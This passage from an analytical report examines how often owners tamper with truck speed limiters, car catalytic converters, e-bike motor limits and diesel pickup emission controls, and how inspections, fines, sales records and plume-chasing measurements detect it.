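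The 239 trucks were going faster than their displayed settings should allow, but this is weaker evidence of conscious lawbreaking by their drivers than Plonka and colleagues take it to be. Ontario accepts that a correctly limited truck can exceed 105 km/h in some conditions, such as downhill, and its law presumes a faulty limiter only at 115 km/h or more. Only 31 of the 239 trucks were going that fast. However, some of the 138 trucks that gave no reading may have had computers altered to block the check. The number of tampered trucks among the 496 could therefore be anywhere from a few dozen to a large majority.

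The pilot confirmed Clarke's warning about roadside checks. The officers' device read only some of the relevant settings, so an owner could enter a false tyre size and still appear to comply. Using the device alone, officers could have charged only 119 of the 496 drivers, the 113 with an illegal setting and the six who refused. To catch the others, officers needed to measure a speed of at least 115 km/h.

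Even modest tampering can remove much of the safety benefit. In a University of Waterloo traffic simulation, a limit of 105 km/h improved safety on uncongested roads, but a limit of 110 km/h brought negligible gains. More than half of the 239 trucks with a legal setting were travelling at 110–114 km/h, fast enough to lose the simulated benefit without drawing a limiter charge.

### American cars with catalytic converters

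Inspectors of American cars had the same difficulty telling tampering from other causes. Catalytic converters came into wide use in the United States in 1975. They remove hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from exhaust, but leaded petrol ruins them, so cars with converters had to use unleaded fuel. National tampering surveys began with EPA's *Motor vehicle tampering survey* (1978) and continued until 1990.

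In EPA's *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980), inspectors put each vehicle into one of four classes. A vehicle counted as "tampered" if someone had removed or disabled at least one emission control, not necessarily the converter. "Arguably tampered" meant tampering was possible but not clear-cut. The Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* reports the corresponding results of the 1984 survey, which covered cars and light trucks of model years 1975 to 1984 in 14 cities.

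| Result | 1979 survey (2,499 vehicles) | 1984 survey (4,426 vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 18% | 22% |
| Arguably tampered | 46.5% | 29% |
| Malfunctioning | 2% | 4% |
| Controls present and apparently working | 33% | About 45% |

Whether tampering increased depends on how one counts the doubtful cases. Clear tampering rose by four percentage points, but doubtful cases fell by more than 17, so the combined share fell from about 65% to 51%. Inspectors may have become better at recognising tampering, or more willing to call it that. The 1984 survey also included cars up to about nine years old, whose owners had had more time to tamper with them.

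The 1984 survey also found that 14% of the vehicles had been run on leaded petrol although they needed unleaded. Some motorists did this to save money, and some wrongly believed that leaded petrol would improve performance. *Tampering with auto emissions*, an article from the period, called using leaded petrol the worst form of tampering because it destroys the converter. In EPA tests, one tank of leaded petrol tripled a car's hydrocarbon emissions and doubled its carbon monoxide on average. So a driver could do much of the damage of removing the converter without touching the exhaust system.

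Even so, the controls reduced pollution. Johnson (1988), in *Automotive Emissions*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, observed that emissions from cars in use kept falling despite high rates of tampering and misuse of leaded fuel. Cars still emitted more hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the standards allowed, but the standards had tightened so much that later cars were cleaner than earlier ones.

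### Why tampering with catalysts became less attractive

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded in *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979) that active enforcement against individual motorists would need a large staff and was probably impractical for the federal government. By 1984 EPA was running a campaign to persuade drivers not to use leaded petrol in cars designed for unleaded (EPA Journal, 1984).

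Inspection was left largely to the states, and many were slow to start. Of the 30 states that had to set up inspection and maintenance programmes, 14 had acceptable ones by the end of 1982 and 12 more had started by September 1984, according to GAO. Many of the programmes had trouble with quality control or enforcement.

Inspectors in Oregon's programme looked under the bonnet for missing or disconnected controls. *Visual Inspections in the Oregon I/M Program* (1985) compared the programme's results with the federal surveys and found less tampering in Oregon than the national average. The comparison supports inspection but doesn't prove that it caused the difference, because Oregon's cars and drivers may have differed from those elsewhere. Inspection should still work better on catalytic converters than on British speed limiters, because an owner can replace a fuse in minutes before a test,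 while putting back a missing converter for one day takes a good deal of money and work.

EPA dealt with leaded petrol by changing what filling stations could sell. In March 1985 it lowered the lead limit from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.50, effective July 1985, and to 0.10, effective January 1986, according to GAO. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) gives fuel switching and engine tampering as two major reasons for the decision, alongside the danger to public health. EPA was unsure how much the new limit would reduce fuel switching and asked for more evidence on this while it considered banning lead in petrol altogether.

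Demand for leaded petrol was falling at the same time. The number of vehicles that needed it fell from 67.4 million in 1981 to 28.1 million in 1986, and a government-sponsored study, *Who owns leaded fuel vehicles*, projected 18.6 million for 1988. By then they would account for less than 10% of the distance driven, down from 40% in 1981. Filling stations therefore had less reason to stock the fuel. This reduced every driver's gain from tampering, even if the chance of being caught stayed as low as before.

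Changes in engine design probably also reduced the gain from removing the converter. Johnson explains that the emission controls of 1968 to 1974 worsened fuel economy, which gave owners a reason to disconnect them. The converter cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, so manufacturers could tune the engine for efficiency again. From 1981 many cars also had an oxygen sensor and a computer that continuously adjusted the fuel supply, and tampering with this system could make the car run worse. A few of 703 cars from the 1981 model year had very high emissions, which Johnson thought were more likely caused by electronic problems than by missing converters or leaded fuel.

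The law also became stricter. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 prohibited private individuals from replacing the converter on their own cars with a plain pipe, and 45 of the 50 states had their own laws against tampering, according to the EPA.

Later exhaust measurements suggest that widespread tampering with car emission controls did not return. The Coordinating Research Council, an American organisation supported by the oil and car industries, analysed roadside readings of carbon monoxide and nitric oxide. CRC (2026) found that for twenty years, cars built in 2000–2003 stayed cleaner than 1992–1993 cars had been when new. For ten years, cars built in 2010–2013 stayed cleaner than 2000–2003 cars had been when new. These averages do not give a tampering rate, but they would be hard to achieve if a fifth of owners were still disabling their emission controls. Fuel, engine design, inspection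 and law all changed within about fifteen years, so their effects cannot be separated.

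## What surveys, sales and police records show: e-bikes and US diesel pickups

An ordinary e-bike in the European Union generally counts as a bicycle, so it has no number plate or yearly test, and there are no inspection records like those for trucks and catalyst cars. Estimates of how many owners have defeated the 25 km/h motor limit come from surveys of riders, sales of tuning kits and police fines. American investigators also lacked inspection data for diesel pickups, but they could make companies hand over sales records.

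### Czech riders with modified bikes

About one Czech e-bike rider in ten has a modified bike, according to a survey by the country's Transport Research Centre. *Users of modified pedelecs* (Bucsuházy, Vedra and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 1,006 completed questionnaires, collected online and in the field. A pedelec is an e-bike whose motor helps only while the rider pedals. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Untruthful answers could cause a larger error. If a third of the riders with modified bikes denied it, the true rate would be 15%.

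Modified bikes were more common among men, younger riders and people who rode further each year. Because riders of modified bikes cover more distance, they make up a larger share of e-bike traffic than of e-bike riders. If they rode one and a half times as far as other riders, for example, they would account for 14% of the total distance.

They also had a worse safety record, judged by helmet use, drinking and experience of crashes. This doesn't show that modified bikes cause more crashes. Someone who rides twice as far has about twice as many chances to crash, and a rider who drinks is at greater risk on a standard bike too. Comparing crashes per kilometre among riders of similar age and habits would better isolate the effect of the extra speed. That effect matters for policy because restoring the limiter would slow these riders down without changing how much they drink or whether they wear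 a helmet.

### Tuning kits sold in Germany

E-bike tuning kits, which often connect directly to the motor, override its 25 km/h limit. Ernst Brust, a publicly appointed and sworn e-bike expert who founded the testing institute Velotech.de, estimated that German riders bought 265,000 kits in 2022. *The Need for Speed* (Kaether, 2024) gives his figures for five years.

| Year | Kits sold | New pedelecs sold | Kits per 100 new pedelecs |
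|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50,000 | 1.0 million | 5 |
| 2019 | 70,000 | 1.4 million | 5 |
| 2020 | 200,000 | 2.0 million | 10 |
| 2021 | 140,000 | 2.0 million | 7 |
| 2022 | 265,000 | 2.2 million | 12 |

Kits per new bike rose about two and a half times, so growth in bike sales accounts for more than half of the fivefold rise that Brust called alarming. The kit figures are also rough, because Brust extrapolated them from what individual shops told him. The fall in 2021 and the jump in 2022 may partly reflect which shops he asked.

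The 12 kits sold per 100 new bikes in 2022 would not be a tampering rate even if the sales figures were exact, because riders can fit a new kit to an old bike. Adding up all five years reduces this problem and gives 725,000 kits for 8.6 million bikes, or about 8%. That would be the tampering rate if every kit were in use on a different bike and Germans rode only bikes bought in those years.

Neither condition holds. Some buyers replace a broken kit, move one to a new bike, never fit it, or ride only on private land, where tuning is legal. These cases and the older bikes still in use make the true rate lower than 8%. Sales by foreign web shops could make it higher, and so could bikes with a faster setting in their own controls, which need no kit. The 8% is close to the Czech 10%, but both figures are rough and come from different countries, so they don't confirm each other.

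Polls on e-bike forums overcount riders who have tuned their bikes, because these riders are more likely to visit such a forum and to answer the question. If 10% of all riders have tuned their bikes and they are four times as likely as others to answer, the poll result would be about 31%. Recruiting more people in the same way would not correct this. The online part of the Czech survey could have a milder form of the same bias, depending on where the researchers found their respondents.

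### Why police and makers miss tuned bikes

Kaether describes arrests for riding tuned e-bikes as fairly rare, because officers seldom notice a tuned bike unless it passes them at high speed. Tuning kits are usually inside the motor housing, which takes tools to open, and riders can turn many of them off with an app or a combination of buttons. In Augsburg, Germany, police followed a man who had ridden past them while pedalling gently, and their speedometer reached 45 km/h. He later admitted that a kit let the motor assist him at up to 99.9 km/h.

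Speed alone is weak evidence of tampering, since a fit rider may lawfully pedal faster than 25 km/h. Ontario's law presumes that a truck's limiter is faulty if the truck reaches 115 km/h. A similar rule for e-bikes would need a threshold well above 25 km/h to avoid penalizing strong cyclists, so it would miss riders who tuned their bikes to 30 or 35 km/h.

Brust proposed that makers add a standard connection through which police could read how much energy a bike used over the last few kilometres. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so overcoming it takes about 2.6 times as much energy per kilometre at 40 km/h as at 25 km/h. The difference would be clear on a flat road in still air, but hills, headwinds and heavy loads also raise energy use, so a high reading would justify a closer inspection more easily than a fine.

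According to Kaether, drive manufacturers can usually detect tuning afterwards, and then refuse to repair the motor or battery, whether or not the warranty has expired. This raises the expected cost of tampering, but mainly for owners whose bikes break down and who use an authorised repairer. It does not address bikes that sellers supply with a faster mode. There appears to be no public independent test of how often manufacturers' systems detect tuning. The German sales estimates suggest that the threat of refused repairs had not stopped demand by 2022, though demand might have grown faster without it.

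Germany permitted the sale of kits when Brust gave his interview, but a rider who uses one on a public road risks a penalty and the loss of their driving licence and insurance cover. According to Brust, insurers refuse cover even if the tuning did not cause the accident, so a rider who seriously injures someone could face bankruptcy. He said France punishes selling, fitting and using kits with fines of up to €30,000 and a year in prison. The Netherlands forbids the sale of kits without approval.

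### Dutch fines and roller benches

The Dutch debate focuses on fatbikes, e-bikes with wide tyres that many teenagers ride. A national injury database recorded no fatbike casualties in 2020 and 301 in 2024, more than half of them aged 12 to 17. Fatbikes became much more popular over the same period, so the increase is weak evidence about tuning.

*Beantwoording Kamervragen uitblijven boetes en inbeslagnames fatbikes* (Karremans, 2026) reports 643 fines for riding or parking an unapproved vehicle in 2023, 4,845 in 2024 and 4,694 in 2025. Vincent Karremans, the Dutch infrastructure minister, was answering an MP's questions about why the fines had stopped rising. He said the 2025 figure would probably grow because it excluded cases prosecutors were still handling.

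The rise in 2024 followed more intensive enforcement, so it doesn't show that tampering increased sevenfold in a year. The offence also covers all kinds of unapproved vehicles, and the statistics don't separate fatbikes from electric scooters. *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (2026), the infrastructure ministry's letter to parliament of 7 July, reports that police imposed another 1,642 fines from January to May 2026. The police said most of these involved a fatbike. At that pace the total for 2026 would be about 3,900, though cases still with prosecutors could again raise it.

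The fines allow a rough estimate of the chance of being caught. The Netherlands has 5 to 6 million e-bikes. If the Czech rate of 10% applied there, 500,000 to 600,000 of them would be modified, and fewer than one in a hundred of their riders would be fined each year, even if all 4,694 annual fines went to them. Over three years the chance would be about 2.5%, a quarter of the 10% assumed in the earlier truck-owner example. The chance is probably higher for fatbike riders, whom the police watch, and lower for someone with a kit on an ordinary-looking bike.

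A first offence also has few consequences for the rider beyond the fine. Police give a warning and, where possible, order the rider to restore the bike. They seize the bike if they find it tuned again within two years, or sometimes if the rider ignores the order. Karremans could not say how many bikes police had seized, because officers may record a fatbike as either a bicycle or a moped.

The MP, Goudzwaard, also asked why fines had fallen despite an investment in 250 new roller benches since 2024. On a roller bench, an officer runs the bike's wheel on rollers and measures the speed at which the motor stops helping. Karremans replied that every police unit had the benches and that he saw no sign of underuse. Officers can also ride the bike while a colleague with a laser gun measures the speed at which the motor cuts out.

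Both tests measure the setting that is active during the check. In the 4 February parliamentary debate recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (2026), Stoffer, another MP, said that a fatbike's computer may offer several modes and that the rider can return to the legal one by pressing a button. Once the bike has passed on the roller bench, officers have no reason to look further. An official document on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation website, gives the same evasion as a reason for changing the rules. It includes a forecast that the number of tuned bikes would stay the same or rise without government action.

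Stoffer asked the government to ban the faster mode itself, as well as its use. Tieman, then infrastructure minister, answered that the law already did so. Nobody may use a bike on a public road if its motor can help above 25 km/h, even if the rider never selects that mode. Riders therefore have no legal excuse in saying they never used it, but an officer still has to find the hidden mode. Ontario's officers had a similar problem with trucks that displayed a legal speed setting.

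A factory-fitted fast mode also makes it harder to separate owners who tamper from makers who cheat. A bike that passes a test in one mode and breaks the limit in another resembles Volkswagen's diesel cars, except that the rider knows about the second mode and controls it. The Dutch fines don't distinguish these bikes from those that owners altered after purchase. Police can reasonably treat both kinds alike, but only inspections of importers and sellers can stop bikes that arrive with the faster mode installed.

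### Foreign web shops and divided supervision

In the Netherlands, the transport inspectorate (ILT) inspects sellers of mopeds, which need approval before sale, and the product safety authority (NVWA) inspects sellers of e-bikes, whose manufacturers declare their own compliance. ILT found in spot checks that sellers on Dutch sites now offer fatbikes only as e-bikes, which puts the bikes under the NVWA's supervision. But the NVWA has limited staff to cover many kinds of products, and it acts on e-bikes mainly when there are signs that a battery could catch fire.

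Foreign sellers are harder to control. Karremans said that inspectors can recognise a banned flavoured vape from an advertisement, but usually have to examine a fatbike itself to tell whether it is illegal. If the seller has no legal entity in the Netherlands or elsewhere in the EU, the agencies can't enforce a measure through the courts. Customs could stop some bikes at the border, but by April 2026 it had seized none and had not been specifically assigned to look for them. More than a billion online purchases entered the EU through the Netherlands in 2024, according to Tieman, so customs could check only a tiny share in any case.

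He had more success with Dutch web shops, which acted when the ministry told them about problems. That probably helps with buyers who pick the first fatbike they find, but a teenager who wants a faster one can still order it from abroad or buy it second-hand.

### From component checks to number plates

The government announced a broader plan in an April 2026 letter to parliament, *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026). Karremans wrote that he intended to tighten the requirements for e-bike parts and have the parts checked before sale. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, would study approval of parts such as the drivetrain or the control system. He also commissioned research into businesses that offer to tune bikes, as a step towards a ban that parliament had requested. Selling a tuning kit, with or without fitting it, is already illegal for a business,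 so the research would also cover businesses that alter a customer's bike without selling a kit.

The plan included a publicity campaign aimed at parents. The letter cites research by TeamAlert, a Dutch youth road safety organisation, which found that teenagers with involved parents more often chose not to tune their fatbikes. This may be partly because these teenagers were already more cautious. Another study for the ministry concluded that reckless riding rarely comes from ignorance of the rules and that young riders are hard to motivate to ride more safely. If so, a campaign that mainly explains the rules would have little effect on them.

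The follow-up, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Vervolg Aanpak Fatbikes* (2026), reached parliament on 4 December. By then the government was studying number plates for all e-bikes. RDW had set out three options two days earlier, which Gelderland Magazine's *Kentekenplicht voor elektrische fietsen* (2026) describes:

- Keep the current system, in which makers declare that their bikes comply, and improve supervision and enforcement.
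- Require national approval of important parts such as the drive, battery, brakes and lights. Each bike would carry an identification number, which would make registration and number plates possible.
- Require national approval of the whole bike, with registration and number plates.

RDW considers approval of the whole bike the most robust long-term solution and approval of parts a possible intermediate step. The government has not chosen between them. Full approval could mean registering 5 to 6 million bikes, and Karremans plans research into feasibility, cost and public acceptance in early 2027. In February, Tieman mentioned licence plates as an option if helmets, a quality mark and an age limit did not work, but warned of a considerable administrative burden.

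Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet onderzoekt kentekenplicht voor alle e-bikes* (2026) explains that an e-bike may currently go on the road unless it breaks certain rules, whereas under an approval system it would need approval before it could be sold. Approval and number plates would help most against bikes that are illegal when sold. A fatbike from a foreign web shop would have no valid plate, and an officer could see that without a roller bench. Plates would help less against tuning kits, because an approved bike keeps its plate after the owner tunes it. Approval could reduce such tampering only if it required drives that resist kits, and truck makers' experience suggests that tamperers would eventually find ways around those too.

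Karremans also wants to put fatbikes in a separate legal category, with a minimum age of 14 and zones where municipalities can ban them. A bike would count as a fatbike if it met two of three criteria, which cover tyre width, weight and saddle. Police can check these more easily than a setting in the bike's computer, though they would need a scale in doubtful cases. Several expert studies had questioned whether this would work, partly because makers could quickly design around it. When asked whether makers would simply fit a narrower tyre and an adjustable saddle, Karremans said that the result would be an ordinary e-bike and that this was fine with him, according to Dagblad010's *Karremans werkt nog met politie aan handhaving fatbikes* (2026). But such a bike could still have an illegal fast mode.

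No one knows how many Dutch e-bikes are tuned. On the day of the December letter, the MPs Van Leijen and Grinwis (2026), in *Het bericht 'Verkeerszaken met fatbikes bijna verdubbeld, vaak met opgevoerd exemplaar'*, asked the minister whether he had his own figures on tuned fatbikes. They were responding to a report from DAS, a legal-expenses insurer, that its traffic cases involving fatbikes had risen from 344 to 672 in the first three quarters of the year. According to the headline, the bikes were often tuned. But disputes that reach an insurer overrepresent crashes, and tuned bikes may crash more often than others, so the share of tuned bikes among these cases would probably be higher than their share on the road.

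### How EPA counted altered pickups

The US EPA had much better sales data than Brust because it can legally demand information from companies. Its 2020 report on diesel pickups drew on about five years of inspections, information requests and interviews. The report covers tampering from 2009 to 2019 in pickups with a maximum loaded weight of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds (3.9 to 6.4 tonnes). It counts only "full deletes", in which someone completely removed or disabled the emission controls.

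The agency had sales figures for 45 of the 57 product lines of delete tunes it knew of, from 28 manufacturers. Manufacturers supplied the figures for 18 lines and distributors supplied those for the other 27. Distributors often sell to each other, so the investigators used only one source per line to avoid counting a tune twice. The total was 352,109 "confirmed" deleted trucks.

The agency then scaled up the distributors' partial figures, assuming they covered a larger share of a product's sales when it found few other websites selling it. This added 205,369 trucks and brought the total to 557,478. About 3.8 million such pickups of model year 2003 or newer were on the road in 2016, which gives the 15%. Without the scaling, the share is 9%.

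EPA's method avoids two problems with the German figures. Sellers typically lock each tune to one truck, so tune sales indicate the number of altered trucks much more reliably than kit sales indicate the number of altered e-bikes. EPA also compared total sales over eleven years with the trucks registered, whereas the German percentages compare each year's kit sales with that year's new bikes.

The total of more than 550,000 is best treated as a minimum for the number of pickups that owners altered in those years. It leaves out the 12 product lines without data, products unknown to the agency, and trucks with only their software changed, even though such tuning alone could triple nitrogen oxide emissions in EPA tests. Part of the industry also operates secretively and keeps sales out of its records. But the 205,369 trucks added by scaling could be too many, so 352,109 is a safer minimum. The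 15% tampering rate is a less reliable minimum than the total, because the fleet may have grown after 2016 and some altered trucks had probably left the road by 2019.

The highest tampering rate EPA's report gives for any state is 26%, in North Dakota. The 40% sometimes quoted for American diesel pickups does not come from the report. EPA chose these pickups partly because tampering appeared especially common among them, so the 15% rate does not apply to other vehicles.

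### Young trucks, and large differences between states

About half of the deleted pickups were no more than three years old when their owners altered them, and over 85% were no more than eight. These figures are approximate, because EPA estimated age by comparing the year a tune was sold with the average model year of the trucks it fits. Even so, they suggest a different pattern from European trucks, whose owners often tamper after a breakdown. Few three-year-old pickups would need a new particulate filter. EPA lists the cost and time of maintenance among owners' motives, but also fuel economy, power and customisation, which give owners a reason to tamper even when the truck is new.

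The differences between states are large. EPA divided the national total among the states using customers' addresses from more than 150,000 invoices in 18 cases, leaving out sales to online retailers.

| State | Estimated deleted pickups | Share of diesel pickups from 2003 or later |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 7,901 | 26% |
| Idaho | 13,474 | 24% |
| Texas | 64,758 | 12% |
| New Jersey | 4,905 | 9% |
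| California | 8,859 | 3% |

California's low figure may reflect its stricter emission rules and enforcement, but the invoices aren't enough to show this. They come from 18 cases, and if those companies sold mainly in other regions, California would look cleaner than it is. A truck bought or altered in one state can also end up in another. These errors probably don't explain the whole gap between 3% and 26%, so owners' behaviour seems to vary a good deal under the same federal law.

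### How half a million trucks pollute like nine million

EPA calculated the extra pollution separately for each product line:

extra emissions = deleted trucks × remaining miles × (emissions per mile after tampering − emissions per mile before)

Trucks altered when young add more pollution, because they have more miles ahead of them and owners drive newer trucks further each year. A modern diesel pickup emits about 0.2 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. In tests of trucks without emission controls, EPA measured roughly 8 to 10 grams per mile, about the level of the 1980s. Where EPA had no test results, it used manufacturers' certified emission levels for trucks with and without the controls, which differed much less. In total, the altered pickups would emit 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides and more than 5,000 extra tons of soot and other particles over their remaining lives.

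The agency expressed the nitrogen oxide figure as an equivalent number of additional compliant trucks. A deleted truck of the newest type emits about 1.6 extra tons over the rest of its life, while a compliant one emits about 0.05 tons over its whole life. Each deletion therefore adds as much nitrogen oxide as putting about 34 more compliant trucks on the road.

| Emission controls before deletion | Deleted trucks | Equivalent compliant trucks | Equivalent per deleted truck |
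|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust recirculation and oxidation catalyst (2003–2006) | 72,904 | 21,016 | 0.3 |
| The same, plus particulate filter (2008–2010) | 129,555 | 184,871 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus nitrogen oxide trap (2007–2012) | 150,954 | 2,623,886 | 17 |
| Filter and selective catalytic reduction (2010 and later) | 204,066 | 6,889,968 | 34 |
| All | 557,478 | 9,719,741 | 17 |

The equivalent of more than 9 million trucks is two and a half times the number of pickups from 2003 or later on the road in 2016. Counting only confirmed deletions would lower it to 5.8 million. The figure also depends on how much compliant trucks emit in everyday driving. If they emitted twice as much per mile as EPA assumed, the figure would fall by about half, even though the deleted trucks would emit the same amount.

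Trucks with selective catalytic reduction accounted for 37% of the deletions but 71% of the equivalent. Tampering matters more as cleaner trucks replace older ones, as Braun and colleagues also found for Canada.

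## Measuring trucks in traffic and tightening periodic tests

EPA's sales records show roughly how many pickups American owners altered, but not which ones. To get a truck repaired, an authority has to find it on the road. Plume chasing lets officers pick out dirty trucks without stopping the clean ones. Schmidt and colleagues used it on 4,969 heavy vehicles, mostly trucks, in 11 campaigns between 2016 and 2023 in Germany, Austria, Denmark, Belgium, Czechia and Slovakia. The share of trucks with suspicious or high nitrogen oxide emissions ranged from 8% to 41%.

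Two of the nine authors also work for Airyx, which makes the measuring instrument, so they have an interest in showing that it works. The Danish Road Traffic Authority, which bought two of the systems, later tested the method with its own inspectors.

### From exhaust plume to red light

The measuring car draws in exhaust through two inlets at the front, about 25 cm above the ground. A tablet uses the ratio of nitrogen oxides to carbon dioxide to rate each truck as a low (green), suspicious (yellow) or high (red) emitter, usually within a minute. One car measured up to 163 trucks in a day. When two trucks drove close together, exhaust from the first could contaminate the reading for the second, so the researchers measured both and discarded the second reading if the first truck was much dirtier.

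A red light does not always mean the truck is breaking the law. Under EU rules, a Euro VI truck's exhaust controls have to work only when the engine coolant is above 70°C, the outside temperature is between −7°C and 35°C, and the altitude is below 1,600 metres. The Danish Road Traffic Authority reports that a powerful truck with little or no load may not reach that coolant temperature even on a motorway. Its catalyst can then lawfully stay inactive.

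False alarms are more likely with trucks built to Euro V, the standard before Euro VI. Their legal limit is 2,000 milligrams per kilowatt-hour, and the red light comes on above 3,500. In one week of Danish checks, 12 of 13 Euro V trucks exceeded 3,500, although inspectors found four of the 13 in working order. The authority proposed doubling the threshold to 7,000. Every Euro VI truck measured above 1,200 during two weeks of checks had a fault, so the only errors with Euro VI trucks were faulty ones that the method missed.

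### Does enforcement explain the gaps between countries?

In the table, "flagged" means suspicious or high.

| Campaign | All trucks flagged | Euro V flagged | Euro VI flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 2019 | 28% | Between 29% and 41% | 22% |
| Germany 2023 | 8% | 33% | 4% |
| Denmark 2020 | 16% | 34% | 9% |
| Slovakia 2023 | 34% | 48% | 29% |
| Czechia 2023 | 41% | 75% | 33% |

Schmidt and colleagues see enforcement as a major reason for these differences. They note that Denmark has high fines and many inspections, and they describe Slovakia and Czechia as having no enforcement. That description is too strong for Czechia, where they also mention regular daytime police checks.

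Newer trucks could also explain Germany's lower flagged share. In 2023, Euro VI trucks made up 92% of those measured in Germany and 81% in Czechia. With Germany's mix of Euro V and Euro VI trucks, Czechia's flagged share would have been about 36% instead of 41%, so the difference in mix accounts for only about 5 of the 33 percentage points between the two countries.

Age differences among Euro VI trucks could matter more. In the Danish checks, none of the 29 Euro VI trucks with less than 350,000 km had a fault, but 18 of the 53 with higher mileage did. Plume chasing flagged 11 of those 18. At that rate, it would flag about 21% of a fleet made up entirely of high-mileage trucks, compared with 33% in Czechia, which suggests that age alone doesn't explain the Czech figure. But with only 53 trucks, the true Danish rate for such trucks could be anywhere from about 12% to 33%, and Danish enforcement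 may have lowered it.

In 2023 the median Euro VI truck emitted 442 milligrams per kilowatt-hour in Germany and 941 in Czechia, while the averages were 567 and 1,174. Both Czech figures were roughly double the German ones. A small group of very dirty trucks would raise the average much more than the median, so much of the Czech fleet seems to emit more. That fits older or poorly maintained trucks better than a minority of tamperers. In Slovakia the average was further above the median, at 1,185 compared with 772, and the researchers measured many trucks above 10,000. An engine emits that much when almost nothing cleans its exhaust, so they suspect rewritten engine software.

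The spread of newer trucks explains Germany's improvement between 2019 and 2023 more simply than tougher policing does. A stricter stage of the Euro VI standard, called Euro VI-D, took effect in 2019, and the share of Euro VI trucks flagged fell from 22% to 4% as the newer models spread. The share of Euro V trucks flagged stayed roughly the same, although tougher policing should have affected their owners too. However, the Euro V trucks were four years older by 2023, and more wear could have hidden some benefit from enforcement.

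The stricter standard can't by itself explain the gap between Germany and Czechia, because it applied to new trucks in both, though Czech roads may have had fewer of the newest trucks. Schmidt and colleagues also think that owners in richer countries probably sell old or faulty trucks to buyers in poorer ones. Trucks are also often measured outside the country where their owner is based. At least half of the trucks in the German campaigns were foreign, and only about 36% of those in Czechia were Czech.

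Denmark is the best case for enforcement, but its figures are hard to compare. Schmidt and colleagues give a flagged share of 16% for the 2020 campaign, while the Danish authority gives 9.7% for what appears to be the same campaign. The lower figure is close to the 9% that Schmidt and colleagues give for Euro VI trucks alone, so the two sources may have counted different groups. The authority measured 1,106 trucks from September 2021 and found 21% between 1,200 and 3,500 and 12% above 3,500. The officers did not know the emission standard of trucks they hadn't stopped, so the 21% includes Euro V trucks with normal emissions. The comparable flagged share is therefore between 12% and 33%, and these figures don't show whether Danish trucks had become dirtier or cleaner.

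Danish police and inspectors had the impression that manipulated trucks had become rarer since early 2018. The authority suggests much higher penalties and a new enforcement strategy may be the reason, but adds that no data support the impression. Enforcement may well have reduced tampering, but the measurements don't establish that it did.

### What inspectors found in flagged trucks

Authorities in every country except Germany inspected flagged trucks, 141 in total. Most had either a defective catalyst system or signs of tampering. In Czechia in 2022, inspectors found tampering in 38% of the high emitters and in none of the suspicious trucks. In Denmark in 2020, the figures were 27% and 10%.

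These results allow a rough estimate of the tampering rate. If 38% of all flagged trucks in Czechia in 2023 had been tampered with, the rate among trucks on Czech motorways would be about 16%. At the same proportion, the rate in Germany would be about 3%. Applying 38% to all flagged trucks probably overstates both rates, because tampering is less common among suspicious trucks than among high emitters. But inspectors also miss some tampering, since finding a hidden emulator can require searching the wiring and sometimes taking much of the truck apart.

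The same specialist from a Danish consultancy took part in both the Czech and the Danish campaigns. Less experienced inspectors did much worse. In Belgium in 2021, they attributed most of the high readings to catalysts that had not yet warmed up. Schmidt and colleagues doubt this, since the trucks had already driven far enough to reach the motorway. Emissions should also fall as a catalyst warms up, but for many of these trucks they stayed high throughout. The researchers think that some of the trucks had falsified temperature readings, a trick that also worked in the DIAS tests. In Austria in 2022, inspectors found nothing wrong with five trucks whose emissions were constantly very high.

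Some faults had nothing to do with tampering. Several Volvo trucks in Czechia lacked a mandatory software update, which owners can miss if they don't use the manufacturer's workshops. In Denmark, most drivers of high emitters already knew about the fault because a warning light was on. A successful tamperer would normally have suppressed that light, so these owners had probably put off the repair.

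The Danish authority suspected manipulation in 11% of its high emitters in 2021–22, compared with the 27% found in 2020. Tampering may have declined, but the later inspectors also had less reason to look for it, because their job was to check whether the exhaust controls worked, and they referred suspected manipulation to the police.

### Night driving and fixed checkpoints

In the 2022 Czech campaign, plume chasing flagged 70% of trucks at night and 39% by day, when the police made their checks. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that owners may use defective or tampered trucks at night to avoid inspection. The difference could also arise because older trucks or trucks from particular countries are more common at night. Separating these explanations would require comparing similar trucks. Whatever the reason, a daytime survey would have missed much of the problem.

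Inspectors also saw fewer trucks, and a smaller proportion of high emitters, when they stayed in one place. Drivers warn each other about checkpoints, which are easier to avoid than a moving measuring car, and the researchers think that some take another road or switch the exhaust controls back on.

Finding these trucks matters because the dirtiest 13–24% of trucks emitted half of all the nitrogen oxides. Schmidt and colleagues calculate that flagged trucks raised average Euro VI emissions by between 23% and 121%, depending on the measurement campaign.

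### How diesels without filters passed inspection

Until recently, garages carrying out periodic tests could not reliably tell whether a diesel car still had its particulate filter. The traditional smoke test measures how much light the exhaust blocks while a mechanic presses the accelerator to the floor. *Diesel particulate filters for light-duty vehicles* (Spreen, Kadijk and van der Mark, 2016) explains why this test missed removed filters. The Dutch limit for diesels registered since July 2008 was 1.5 on the smoke meter's scale. A modern diesel scores about 0.03 with a working filter and usually below 0.5 without one, so an owner could remove the filter and still pass easily.

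Dutch garages did not smoke-test many newer cars because they could read the cars' fault codes instead, and a car with rewritten software showed none.

Visual checks helped little. Dutch garages have had to look for the filter since May 2018, according to Staatscourant (2021), the Dutch government gazette. But people who remove a filter often take out only the inner element and leave the housing, the government told parliament in Tweede Kamer (2020). Inspectors are not allowed to dismantle the exhaust to look inside. In Belgium, journalists at the broadcaster VRT removed the filter from their own car and it still passed inspection, according to The Brussels Times' *Removed particulate filters not detected during technical inspections*.

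### Counting particles at the tailpipe

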